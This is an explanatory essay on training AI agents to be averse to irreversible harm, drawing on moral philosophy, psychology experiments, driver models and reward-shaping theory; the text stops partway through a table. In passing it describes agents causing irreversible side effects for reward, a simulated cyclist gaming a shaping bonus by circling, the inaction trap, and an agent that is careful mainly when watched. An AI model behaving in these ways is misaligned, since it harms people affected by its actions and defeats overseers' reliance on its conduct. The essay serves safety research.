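# Training agents to be averse to causing irreversible harm

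## What it means for an agent to be averse to causing irreversible harm

An agent averse to causing irreversible harm holds back from acts that might do someone damage that can't be undone. For example, when a truck stopped at the kerb just before a crosswalk hides anyone about to step out, a careful driver slows down and looks past the truck's front edge. The driver does this before seeing any child, because one might be there, though usually there isn't.

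Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003), in *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, tracked the gaze of 72 people as they drove through this scene in a simulator. No pedestrian appeared. The share who looked past the edge of the truck was 9.5% among novices aged 16 or 17, 28.6% among experienced drivers in their late teens and twenties, and 57.1% among drivers aged 60 to 75. Only the difference between the novices and the oldest group was statistically significant here, and glances measure attention to a risk, not aversion to causing a death. Still, the pattern suggests that people learn this caution, and hardly any of the older drivers can have learned it by hitting a pedestrian.

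An agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test world where the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the short route, the agent pushes a box into a spot from which it can never move the box back. This is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an agent that learns well will take the short route and push the box. Similarly, a driving agent rewarded only for prompt arrival has no reason to slow down beside the truck.

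### Three asymmetries

A driver who only weighed expected gains and losses might still slow down near children, because even a small chance of killing a child can outweigh a few seconds saved. Aversion to causing irreversible harm adds three distinct weights to this calculation. The agent treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, gives a harm more weight than an equal benefit, and gives a permanent loss more weight than a repairable one.

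The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates the difference between causing and allowing harm with a well-known pair of cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two equally bad, and others disagree, but it is clear that Smith killed the boy and Jones let him die. Intention does not determine whether someone caused a harm or allowed it, since a driver who runs into someone without noticing has still killed that person. On many accounts, bodily movement does not determine it either, since an actor can spoil a performance by staying at home. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" when people judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. Calling this a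 bias assumes that the judgement is a mistake.

Weighing harm more heavily than benefit is a separate matter. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, a mild drug cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 die of the disease. A harsh drug cures 80 and kills 20. Eighty patients survive either way, yet doctors favour the mild drug. To account for this preference, the paper measures an agent's harm against a baseline, the course of events to which the agent's effects are compared, which here is no treatment. The harsh drug harms ten patients, those it kills who would have lived without it. A harm-averse agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit, where λ is the strength of the aversion. At λ = 0 the agent is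 indifferent between the drugs, and at any higher value it picks the mild one.

A harm-averse agent differs from a risk-averse one. In one example, an assistant manages a woman's investment. The risk-averse assistant never makes a trade that would add a guaranteed $10 to her return, and may cancel the investment instead, because it cannot distinguish losses it causes from swings in the market. The harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return.

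Rankings by harm can be circular. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a tuberculosis example in which strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, yet weak antibiotics are more harmful than no treatment. This happens because the baseline changes with each comparison. If the baseline stays fixed, as it does for Richens and colleagues, every act has a single score and the ranking is consistent.

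Irreversible harm is damage to someone's interests that no later action can undo, such as a death or the loss of the only copy of some data. Some irreversible actions, such as burning scrap paper, harm nobody. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how software agents can change course, sorts an agent's actions into those that leave nothing to undo, those it can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those it cannot compensate for. Destructive actions, meaning commands that delete or overwrite data, are often of the last kind. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) also considers the cost of undoing an action, because being able to undo it helps little if the cost is too high.

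Economics offers one argument for giving irreversible losses extra weight. According to *Metis AI* (2026), Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the choice open has value because better information may arrive. For example, a driver who slows down can speed up again once the crosswalk comes into view. A planner that accounts for what it will learn later includes this value without any special aversion to irreversible harm, but one that evaluates each decision as if it were final omits it and commits too early.

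The table below shows that an agent can have any one of these weights without the other two. Each agent counts one kind of item double and takes everything else at face value. The numbers are changes in someone's welfare from its current level, and every change is repairable unless marked permanent. A repairable loss of 10 includes the trouble of repairing it.

| Agent | Cause a loss of 10, or allow another person's loss of 10 | Take 10 from one person to give another 10, or do nothing | Cause a permanent loss of 10, or a repairable loss of 10 |
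|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles whatever it causes, good or bad | −20 or −10: allows the loss | −20 + 20 = 0, or 0: indifferent | −20 or −20: indifferent |
| Doubles losses, whoever causes them | −20 or −20: indifferent | −20 + 10 = −10, or 0: does nothing | −20 or −20: indifferent |
| Doubles permanent changes | −10 or −10: indifferent | −10 + 10 = 0, or 0: indifferent | −20 or −10: picks the repairable loss |

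Few people would want the agent in the top row, which gives extra weight to the good it does as well as the harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that doing good, unlike doing harm, has no special moral significance. The aversion that matters here uses all three weights, so the designer has to choose how to combine them. If each weight alone doubles the count, a permanent loss that the agent causes counts eight times if the weights are multiplied and four times if their increases are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's objection to assuming that moral factors add rather than multiply.

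### Fast reactions and calculated ones

Two drivers can slow down equally at the truck but reach that decision through different mental processes. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes three decision systems in people. The model-based system works through a tree of possible acts and their results, then picks the act that leads to the best result. The model-free system uses a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an act has proved in this kind of situation, without working out the results again. It is quick, but it misleads when an act that usually does harm would do good this time. The Pavlovian system adds fixed reflexes of approach and withdrawal, including a tendency to freeze when something bad is about to happen.

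In Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, the cached value of an act changes after each decision in proportion to the gap between how well the decision turned out and how well the value predicted it would. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) adapt this algorithm to moral choices in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. People seem to rely more on model-free learning when they learn to avoid harming others than when they learn to avoid harming themselves (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*). A cached value belongs to the act and its setting, so it can stay low even when the person knows that no harm will follow. This may be why people tense up when they fire a fake gun at someone.

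An agent's reluctance to cause harm can be about the outcome, the act, or both. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, ask the reader to imagine punching their own mother in the face. Part of the reluctance is about her pain. This is outcome aversion, a reluctance to see a bad result come about, whoever or whatever causes it. Another part is about swinging a fist at her, and people can feel it without thinking of her pain. This is action aversion, a reluctance to perform a type of act, whatever its result this time.

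Action aversion corresponds only loosely to cached values, and outcome aversion only loosely to calculation. A person can flinch at the sight of an injury without calculating anything, and can conclude after long thought that a rule against deleting the only copy of a file deserves no exceptions. Crockett likewise attributes rule-like moral judgements to several systems acting together. For a machine, the type of aversion affects whether it has reason to interfere with others. Outcome aversion alone gives a driving agent as much reason to interfere with someone else's dangerous driving as to correct its own, whereas action aversion only gives it reason to avoid driving dangerously itself.

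### Three ways to build the aversion in

Reward shaping means adding terms to the training reward to steer what the agent learns. A designer might subtract points for every collision, or for every fast pass close to a parked truck, so that dangerous behavior lowers the agent's reward before anyone gets hurt. Leike and colleagues suggest penalizing irreversible actions in general. Whether any such penalty works depends on its size relative to the reward for the task.

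A prior is a tendency that an agent has before a given stage of training. A language model learns to predict human text, which often describes people hesitating before they destroy things, so an agent built on such a model may start with some of that hesitation. A designer can also write a prior by hand, such as a rule of thumb about which actions are reversible. Both kinds of prior are appealing because the agent doesn't have to learn by causing accidents.

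A constraint limits harm separately from the reward. The limit can apply to the average amount of harm or to each act. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits the average. Its driving agent tries to perform the task well while keeping its average level of "fear", an internal signal that predicts danger, within a set bound. *Brain-SAD* (2026) also places a fear-based constraint on a driving policy. An average limit can allow one terrible act among many harmless ones. A limit on each act rules this out, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action when every option carries some risk. In practice, constraints can differ little from reward shaping, since *Self-Aware Active Learning* applies its limit during training by giving the fear signal an adjustable weight alongside the reward.

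### Four tests

An agent could slow down at the truck for poor reasons, or slow down everywhere. Four tests help distinguish a useful aversion from behavior that only resembles it: the caution begins before harm is certain, persists when the reward for the task increases, extends to new kinds of victims, and disappears when nobody is at risk.

An agent that becomes cautious only after it sees a hazard may be too late to prevent harm. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) added pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles emerging from behind obstacles to recorded traffic, then searched a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe response. They call an encounter reactive if some manoeuvre still avoids the collision once the hazard is visible, and anticipatory if the search found a safe manoeuvre only for a driver who could see the hazard earlier. In the anticipatory encounters with pedestrians, a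 rule-based planner that responded only to visible traffic hit the pedestrian every time, while a version that drove more slowly throughout hit the pedestrian in 11.6% of cases.

A simple test of a driving agent's aversion to harm is to double its reward for arriving early and see whether it passes the truck any faster. In the scheme of Richens and colleagues, a large enough benefit always outweighs a given harm because λ, the weight on harm, is finite. A designer may want that for an ambulance, but an ordinary bonus should not change how the agent drives near people.

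An agent may encounter kinds of victim that were absent from its training, which is a case of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Human aversion is an uncertain guide here because it responds to appearances. Miller and Cushman note that people dislike stabbing a lifelike mannequin but hardly anyone minds cutting a watermelon, though neither can be hurt. Similarly, an agent that has learned to be cautious only around shapes like a walking adult may not be cautious around a child on a sledge. Richens and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only what happened, without comparing it to what would have happened otherwise, leads to needlessly harmful choices after some shift in how actions produce outcomes, even if the agent is retrained under the new conditions.

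The last test guards against the inaction trap, in which an agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. Leike and colleagues warn that measuring side effects against a baseline of doing nothing can push an agent into this trap. Milder forms of it are common. With the pedestrian removed, the slower planner in *OnCue* covered 23.9 metres in four seconds, while the ordinary planner covered 40.9. When Ma and colleagues added demonstrations of safe manoeuvres to the training of a learned planner, its collision rate in reactive encounters fell from 78.4% to 23.7%. The distance it covered in eight seconds with no hazard present also fell, from 71.1 to 58.4 metres. Slower driving does not explain the whole improvement, because collisions still fell by 35.1 percentage points in the encounters where, with the hazard removed, the planner trained with the demonstrations drove at least as far as the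 one trained without them.

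## Experiments on people's aversion to harmful acts

People feel some aversion to harmful acts even when they know nobody is at risk. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to simulate hammering, shooting and stabbing a man they knew they could not hurt, and measured how their bodies reacted. Later experiments examined whether this kind of aversion shapes moral judgements, and whether those judgements match what people do when they believe someone will really suffer.

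### Pretending to kill

The researchers recruited 108 people aged 18 to 35 for a study of "pretend actions", and mentioned harm only after taking everyone's resting measurements. One group performed five acts, the first four on a research assistant who played the victim. They swung a hammer at his shin, hitting a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg. They used a rock to smash a rubber hand at the end of his sleeve, fired a heavy metal replica handgun at his face, and drew a rubber knife across his throat. For the fifth act, they smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table.

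Before each act, the experimenter explained that it was pretend and would cause no harm. She then left the room for a minute while the participant held the hammer or gun and thought about using it. After the act, she drew a curtain in front of the victim, and the participant sat quietly for another minute.

A second group watched another experimenter do the same things. A third group performed five harmless acts that took about as much effort: hammering an imaginary nail, cracking a rubber nut with a rock, misting an imaginary plant, slicing a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife, and knocking the dust out of a hand broom. Comparing the people who watched with those who acted helps distinguish outcome aversion from action aversion. If people dislike only the victim's pain, they should find watching as unpleasant as doing, because the outcome is the same, but if they dislike the act itself,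 they should find doing it worse.

The researchers measured the reaction by estimating how strongly each person's blood vessels resisted blood flow. Small vessels narrow under some kinds of stress, including feeling threatened, which raises the resistance. The estimate, called total peripheral resistance, is the average pressure in the arteries divided by the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute, multiplied by 80. The table gives the average change from rest.

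| Group | Waiting to act or watch | Sitting quietly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the pretend attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched the pretend attacks | 34 | 10 |
| Performed the harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

Resistance rose significantly more among the people who performed the attacks than in either of the other groups. In the first minute of waiting, before anyone had done or seen anything, it rose by an average of 89.8 among people about to perform an attack, 30.7 among people about to watch one, and 29.9 among people about to do something harmless. The slight grimace that the assistant made during each attack therefore cannot explain the difference. However, individuals varied a great deal, and the gap of 41 between performers and watchers in the waiting period is only a little over half a standard deviation.

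The participants knew the acts were harmless, and only one person refused to perform any of them. If they had suspected that the gun was loaded, their blood vessels might have narrowed from fear of killing someone. Since they had no reason for that fear, some of the reaction must come from something other than a belief that harm will follow.

Participants might still have pictured an injury without believing in it. Cushman and colleagues reply that the watchers should have pictured the same injury. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a person holding the gun may picture the wound more vividly than a bystander. Participants may also have felt ashamed of doing something that looks depraved. The harmless acts controlled for the strain of performing in front of an experimenter, but not for this shame.

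Only the physiological measurements distinguished people who performed the attacks from people who watched them. Both groups reported feeling worse afterwards than people who did harmless things, and by similar amounts.

The same paper links this kind of stress to moral judgement. In a separate experiment, volunteers counted backwards in sevens, a standard stress test, and then considered pushing one person off an overloaded lifeboat to save everyone else on board. Among the 51 people with usable data, those whose blood vessels narrowed more while counting rated the push as less acceptable (a correlation of −0.31). Their yes-or-no answers were not related to this narrowing.

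An aversion to how an act looks and feels would not cover signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb. Cushman and colleagues point out that these acts involve none of the movements that people associate with a suffering victim. An unpublished experiment by Dillon and Cushman, described in a later paper, tested this with pretend harm. Some participants considered pulling the trigger of a gun by hand or hitting a foot with a hammer. Others considered pulling the trigger with a string or dropping the hammer from a rope over a pulley. Blood pressure rose more when participants considered the ordinary methods, although the imagined injury was the same.

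### Disliking the act and disliking the suffering

*Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) examines whether people condemn harm because they are averse to the act itself or to the suffering it causes. Its questionnaire measures each aversion separately. Nine questions described acts that look bad but injure nobody, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife, or shooting at a consenting friend behind bulletproof glass. Fourteen described pain that the participant only witnesses, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Participants rated how much each would upset them, from 1 to 7. Eleven more questions covered ordinary annoyances, such as hearing the birthday song a hundred times in a row, to measure how easily a person gets upset in general.

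Participants also judged dilemmas in which someone harms or kills one person to save several others. The table shows how strongly their condemnation of this choice was associated with each aversion in the first three experiments.

| How the researchers gave the questionnaire | Participants | Correlation with action aversion | Correlation with outcome aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
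| Two to three years after the dilemmas | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| One aversion per person, with the questions hidden among others | 73 for each aversion | 0.49 | 0.15 |

In the first experiment, people may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. The second and third experiments made this harder, and in both, the correlation between outcome aversion and condemnation was too weak to be statistically significant. Action aversion still predicted condemnation. In the second experiment, it did so even after the researchers controlled for a standard measure of empathy, which also predicted condemnation.

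Suffering may matter more to moral judgement than the dilemmas suggest, because every dilemma had potential victims on both sides. A person who hates suffering therefore had a reason to condemn the harmful choice and a reason to approve of it. Miller and colleagues removed this conflict in their fifth experiment, about a terminally ill man who asks another man to kill him. One group rated how wrong each of 23 methods would be, a second rated how much suffering each would cause, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act out each method in a film, with no risk to the other actor.

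Wrongness correlated at 0.66 with how upsetting the method was to act out and at 0.68 with the suffering it would cause. These two measures barely correlated with each other (0.13), and together they accounted for 79% of the variation in wrongness. These figures compare averages for 23 methods, which removes most of the differences between individuals, so they should be higher than the figures in the table. They show that how upsetting an act is to perform and how much suffering it causes can each make it seem worse.

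The aversion may also extend beyond familiar movements. In the fourth experiment, action aversion correlated at 0.38 with condemnation in dilemmas about direct physical harm, and at 0.31 in dilemmas where the harm was an indirect side effect. The second correlation became marginal once the researchers controlled for age, gender, religiosity and general sensitivity. Miller and colleagues suggest that people can be averse to an abstract kind of act, such as "doing harm", as well as to stabbing or shoving. Aversion to the abstract kind is more useful in a software agent, because the keystrokes that delete the only copy of a database look much like any others.

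### How an aversion can outlive the harm

Miller and colleagues explain action aversion with a theory that Cushman developed separately. A child who hits someone sees the victim cry and may be punished. Each time, the value the child has stored for hitting falls, until the thought of hitting is unpleasant even when the child isn't thinking of the victim. On this theory, action aversion is a cached value, while weighing outcomes is model-based planning.

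A small example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that an act does harm worth −10 each time, and that its cached value starts at 0. After each performance, the learner moves the cached value three-tenths of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (result − old value)

The first harmful result lowers the value from 0 to −3. The second lowers it by 0.3 × 7, to −5.1. After five harmful results, someone replaces the knife with a rubber one, and from then on each result is 0.

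| Performances | Cached value while the act does harm | Cached value after the switch to rubber |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8.3 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | −5.1 | −4.1 |
| 3 | −6.6 | −2.9 |
| 4 | −7.6 | −2.0 |
| 5 | −8.3 | −1.4 |

Now suppose the learner can earn 5 points by using the rubber knife, or 0 by refusing, and the cached value reflects only harm. A planner that knows about the switch expects no harm, so it calculates 0 + 5 = 5 and uses the knife. A learner that relies on the cached value calculates −8.3 + 5 = −3.3 and refuses. Because it refuses, it never finds out that the knife is harmless, so the value stays at −8.3. If someone made it use the knife twice, the value would rise to −4.1 and the learner would choose to use it.

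A learner that averages the two estimates of harm gets −4.2. Adding the 5 points brings the total to 0.8, so it uses the knife. The volunteers behaved similarly, since nearly all of them carried out the attacks while their blood vessels narrowed. The reverse mistake is more dangerous. A new button that kills someone has a cached value of 0 at first, so a learner without a planner will press it for 5 points.

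Cached values depend on the setting, so swinging a hammer at a shin can have a very low value while swinging one at a nail has a high one. A rubber knife at a throat looks enough like a real one to trigger the value cached for the real act. Few of the volunteers are likely to have shot anyone, but people also learn which acts are bad by watching and listening to others. If this is right, an agent could in principle acquire a similar aversion from examples and descriptions, without hurting anybody in training.

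The theory also offers an explanation of omission bias. People can come to associate specific acts, such as stabbing and shoving, with suffering, whereas doing nothing accompanies good and bad results alike. Miller and colleagues argue that people therefore feel no comparable aversion to letting harm happen, and judge it less harshly. On this account, omission bias comes partly from how people learn, which leaves open whether it is a mistake.

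Other experiments provide evidence for the learning mechanism. Lockwood and colleagues found that people rely more on model-free learning to avoid harming others than to avoid harming themselves, and that this reliance varied with people's moral judgements. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) similarly reports that people plan less when they choose for someone else, and that how much less depends on how much they care about others.

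The evidence for two separate systems is weaker for harm than for reward, however. In *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) noted that there was good evidence of separate planning and habit systems when people seek rewards, but that the picture was much less clear when people avoid punishment. Miller and colleagues also allow that a harmful act might automatically call up a faint idea of the victim's injury, and that this idea might be what feels bad. The pretend attacks cannot settle the question because each participant performed each act only once, which left no way to see whether the reaction faded with harmless repetition at the rate a cached value would.

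### Choosing when someone will suffer

An aversion matters most if it changes what people do. McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017), in *Killing for the greater good*, put 222 students into virtual-reality versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. In one scene, the students could pull a lever to send a runaway railcar towards one person instead of five. In the other scene, they could stop the railcar by pushing a man off a platform into its path. The students used the lever to save the five in 93% of cases, but only 52% of the students pushed the man.

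The researchers measured arousal through skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and scored it in standard deviations from each student's own average. Arousal was higher when saving the five required a push (0.13) than when it required pulling a lever (0.04). Among students who acted in both scenes and had usable readings, arousal fell from 0.34 before the push to 0.02 afterwards, but there was no such fall around the lever pull. This is what one would expect of a signal that holds people back until they act.

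Arousal was only weakly linked to behavior, though. It averaged 0.12 among students who pushed the man and 0.15 among those who didn't, and a test of whether it explained the difference between the two scenes did not reach significance. Arousal was also higher in the scene with the man on the platform even when saving the five required no push. Most students encountered that scene first, so novelty may account for some of the difference.

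McDonald and colleagues think concern for reputation best fits their results, because it is easier to see who pushed a man than to trace a death to whoever pulled a lever. If so, part of the human aversion is a fear of blame, and a designer who copied that aversion might get an agent that is careful mainly when it is being watched.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students a choice that, unlike one in a virtual reality headset, they could believe was real. Each of 192 students entered a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but only 12 students said afterwards that they had been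 certain it wouldn't. The students' average discomfort was 5.34 on a scale of 1 to 7.

Of the students with real mice, 16% let the five mice be shocked, while 34% of the 83 students who only read about the same situation said they would. The students with real mice had also judged ten written dilemmas a week or two earlier, and their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. But those who had approved more of harming one to save several doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

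These results limit what questionnaires can show about action aversion, but they provide little evidence about the aversion to stabbing or shooting, because the victims were animals and the harmful act was pressing a button, which should provoke little aversion on the cached-value account. Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that hypothetical judgements cannot replace the study of real decisions but questioned the paper's interpretation of its data. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed to an experiment with the opposite result, in which real children stood to lose meals, and warned against generalizing from choices about pain.

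Bostyn and other colleagues later ran a similar experiment with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a real, painful electric shock and giving the shock to a third person instead. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants who wanted to intervene had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder.

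This time people's answers to written dilemmas did predict their choices, but only moderately, and Bostyn calls the connection very modest. One experiment varied how close participants stood to the people who might receive the shock, and this made no significant difference. That counts against the idea that people always find it harder to harm someone nearby, although pressing on a person's shoulder is very different from pushing them off a platform.

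After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. Some gave reasons based on neither action aversion nor the number of victims. One person preferred to spare the individual sitting alone because the other two had each other.

People's statements about harm therefore only partly predict their behavior. A language model learns mostly from statements, so any caution it picks up from human text may be closer to what people say they would do than to what they actually do.

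### When every option does some harm

Most of these experiments let people avoid causing harm by doing nothing. *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) removed that option and found that the aversion is narrower than it had seemed. Its six studies, with 2,152 participants, compared two versions of a choice. In the first, the less harmful option did no harm at all. In the second, both options did some harm, and the extra harm from the more harmful option brought the same extra benefit as in the first version, or a smaller one.

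| Extra harm, and what it buys | Accepted when a harmless option exists | Accepted when every option does harm |
|---|---|---|
| One more acre of rainforest razed, to feed 400 more families | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Life support withdrawn from one more dying child, to save money for cancer research | 28.6% | 69.9% |
| $1 more for the opposing political party's group, to give $2 more to one's own | 35.1% | 67.5% |
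| A hole in the ozone layer half an inch larger, to feed 3 million more children | 21.6% | 61.5% |

The donations in the third row were real, since the researchers donated according to a raffle winner's choice. The starkest result is in the second row, where participants were more willing to let an extra child die for $49,200 when another child would die by their decision anyway than for $60,000 when they could leave life support alone.

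Some people may simply look for efficient sacrifices, in which the second death saves more people than the first. Berman and Kupor tested this with a runaway trolley. When participants could push one person to save three or push nobody, 25.5% pushed. When they had to choose between pushing one person to save three and pushing two to save five, 38.6% chose to push two, although the second death saved fewer people than the first. The share rose to 59.3% when the second death saved more people than the first. So efficiency matters, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. Someone was going to die in every version, so participants were trying to avoid killing anyone themselves.

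The harm-averse agent that Richens and colleagues describe demands the same benefit for each unit of harm, so it would treat an extra acre of rainforest alike in both versions. People act more as if the first harm counted for a fixed amount on top of its size. Suppose that each acre destroyed counts as 3 units of harm, that destroying any rainforest at all adds another 4, and that feeding 400 more families counts as 5 units of benefit. Razing the first acre then does 7 units of harm, which is more than the benefit, but razing the second does only 3, which is less.

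Even people who claim absolute principles follow this pattern. In one study, 76.2% of participants said that no benefit, however great, could justify cutting down tropical rainforest. Yet 42.0% of them chose to raze an acre to build four more water-treatment facilities when they could have avoided any destruction, and 67.1% did so when they had to destroy an acre anyway. Berman and Kupor suggest that people who have to break a principle want to make sure breaking it is worthwhile.

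They also suggest that a second violation may come more easily moments after the first than a month later, because people group the two together. They did not test this, but it is a reason to be careful about copying human aversion into machines. A coding agent with the same pattern might hesitate before deleting the first file, then become less careful as the damage grows.

### What drivers' behavior shows

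People constantly manage the risk of serious harm when they drive. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) tries to use a single rule to explain how drivers behave in many situations. Its model surrounds the car with a risk field, which represents how likely the driver thinks an event such as a collision is at each point on the road. Multiplying this belief by how bad the event would be gives the driver's perceived risk. A controller then steers the car and sets its speed to keep this risk below a threshold.

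For example, suppose the threshold is 10 and a driver rates the severity of hitting a parked car at 1,000. The driver will accept a 1% chance of hitting it. If the driver rates the severity of hitting a child at 100,000, the acceptable chance falls to 0.01%, and the driver has to slow down or move over until the perceived chance is that low. In this model, the threshold works like a constraint because arriving early cannot justify any risk above it. Below the threshold, the driver has no reason to be more careful.

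The model's predictions matched published findings on all seven aspects of driving that the researchers tested: curve sharpness, lane width, obstacles, roadside objects, car following, overtaking, and oncoming traffic. This supports the idea that drivers keep perceived risk within a limit, but it doesn't show whose safety concerns them. A crash in any of these situations could injure the driver, so a driver who cared about nobody else might behave the same way.

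The model's origins also suggest that it concerns risk to the driver. According to IO+'s *Self-driving cars drive ‘more like humans’ with new algorithm*, the field indicates how much risk drivers think they themselves are running. Kolekar traces the idea to Gibson and Crooks, who proposed in 1938 that motorists sense a field of risk around them as they drive through traffic. The calculation would work equally well with a penalty for a stranger's death, but the model's match with these seven kinds of behavior cannot show that drivers apply one.

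Speed and clearance near pedestrians could separate the two motives better, because a collision endangers the pedestrian far more than the driver. An experiment could compare how drivers pass a person at the kerb and a steel post of the same width. The post would do more damage to the car, so a driver who gave the person more room would be showing concern for the victim, or at least fear of the legal consequences. Adding a mannequin that drivers know is a mannequin would test action aversion. If they gave it more room than the post, they would be reacting to how the act looks, since nobody could get hurt.

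Drivers' bodily signals need the same kind of comparison before anyone treats them as a measure of concern for others. A driver's heart may race because of danger to the driver, to someone else or to both, and training a driving agent on the driver's pulse does not separate these causes.

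## How strong a penalty, a constraint or a prior must be in theory

A designer who builds an aversion into an agent has to decide how strong to make it. If it is too weak, a large enough reward for the task outweighs it, but if it is too strong, the agent may learn slowly or do nothing useful. In simple settings, the designer can calculate the required strength mathematically.

### Extra rewards that cannot create an aversion

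Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an early experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In a simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can keep gaining 1 point per round trip without ever reaching the goal.

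Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new situation s′:

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. The policies that were best without the extra reward are still the best with it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

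To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γ × Φ(s′) on the right, gives an equation of the same form for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), with the extra reward included in the immediate reward. The extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same.

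Suppose an agent can take a short route to its goal by pushing a box into a spot from which it can never move it back. The designer gives a potential of −20 to every situation in which the box is stuck and 0 to all others, including the end of the task, with no discounting (γ = 1). The agent loses 20 points when it pushes the box but gets them back when it reaches the goal, because the potential rises from −20 to 0. The short route is still the best, so the agent still learns to push the box.

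Shaping of this kind can still speed up learning when the reward already penalizes harm. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart. If only a crash is penalized, the agent can't tell the other positions apart until it has learned which ones lead to a crash. With a potential that falls as the pole tilts, it learns much sooner that tipping over is bad. Similarly, a driving agent could learn caution earlier from a low potential for driving fast beside a parked truck, if the reward already penalizes hitting people.

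Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent given potential-based shaping rewards learns exactly as it would without them if the potentials were added to its initial Q-values. The shaping therefore works like a prior that experience can overwrite. Wiewiora also warns that starting values below the true ones can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a designer who marks most of the world as dangerous may make training take longer.

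Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of a different form can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. To add an aversion that the reward lacks, a designer has to change which policy is best, so the agent must not be able to earn the penalty back.

### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) bases its penalty on the assumption that an agent can foresee danger a short time ahead. Specifically, it assumes that harm follows within H steps of a fatal mistake, whatever the agent does next. The penalty is large enough if the most rewarding harmful course scores less than the least rewarding safe one. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* uses the same approach.

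Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the episode end when the harm occurs. The least rewarding safe course scores 0. The most rewarding harmful course earns 1 point per step for H steps and then incurs the penalty P, discounted by γ^H because it comes H steps later. The rewards add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1) = (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

The harmful course scores less than 0 if γ^H × P is greater than this sum, which means that

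P > (1 − γ^H) / ((1 − γ) × γ^H)

The formula in *Self-Aware Active Learning* reduces to this bound if we drop its extra term for the fear signal. The table gives the bound for a discount of 0.99.

| Steps from fatal mistake to harm | Most the agent can earn first | Weight of the penalty after discounting | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 10.6 |
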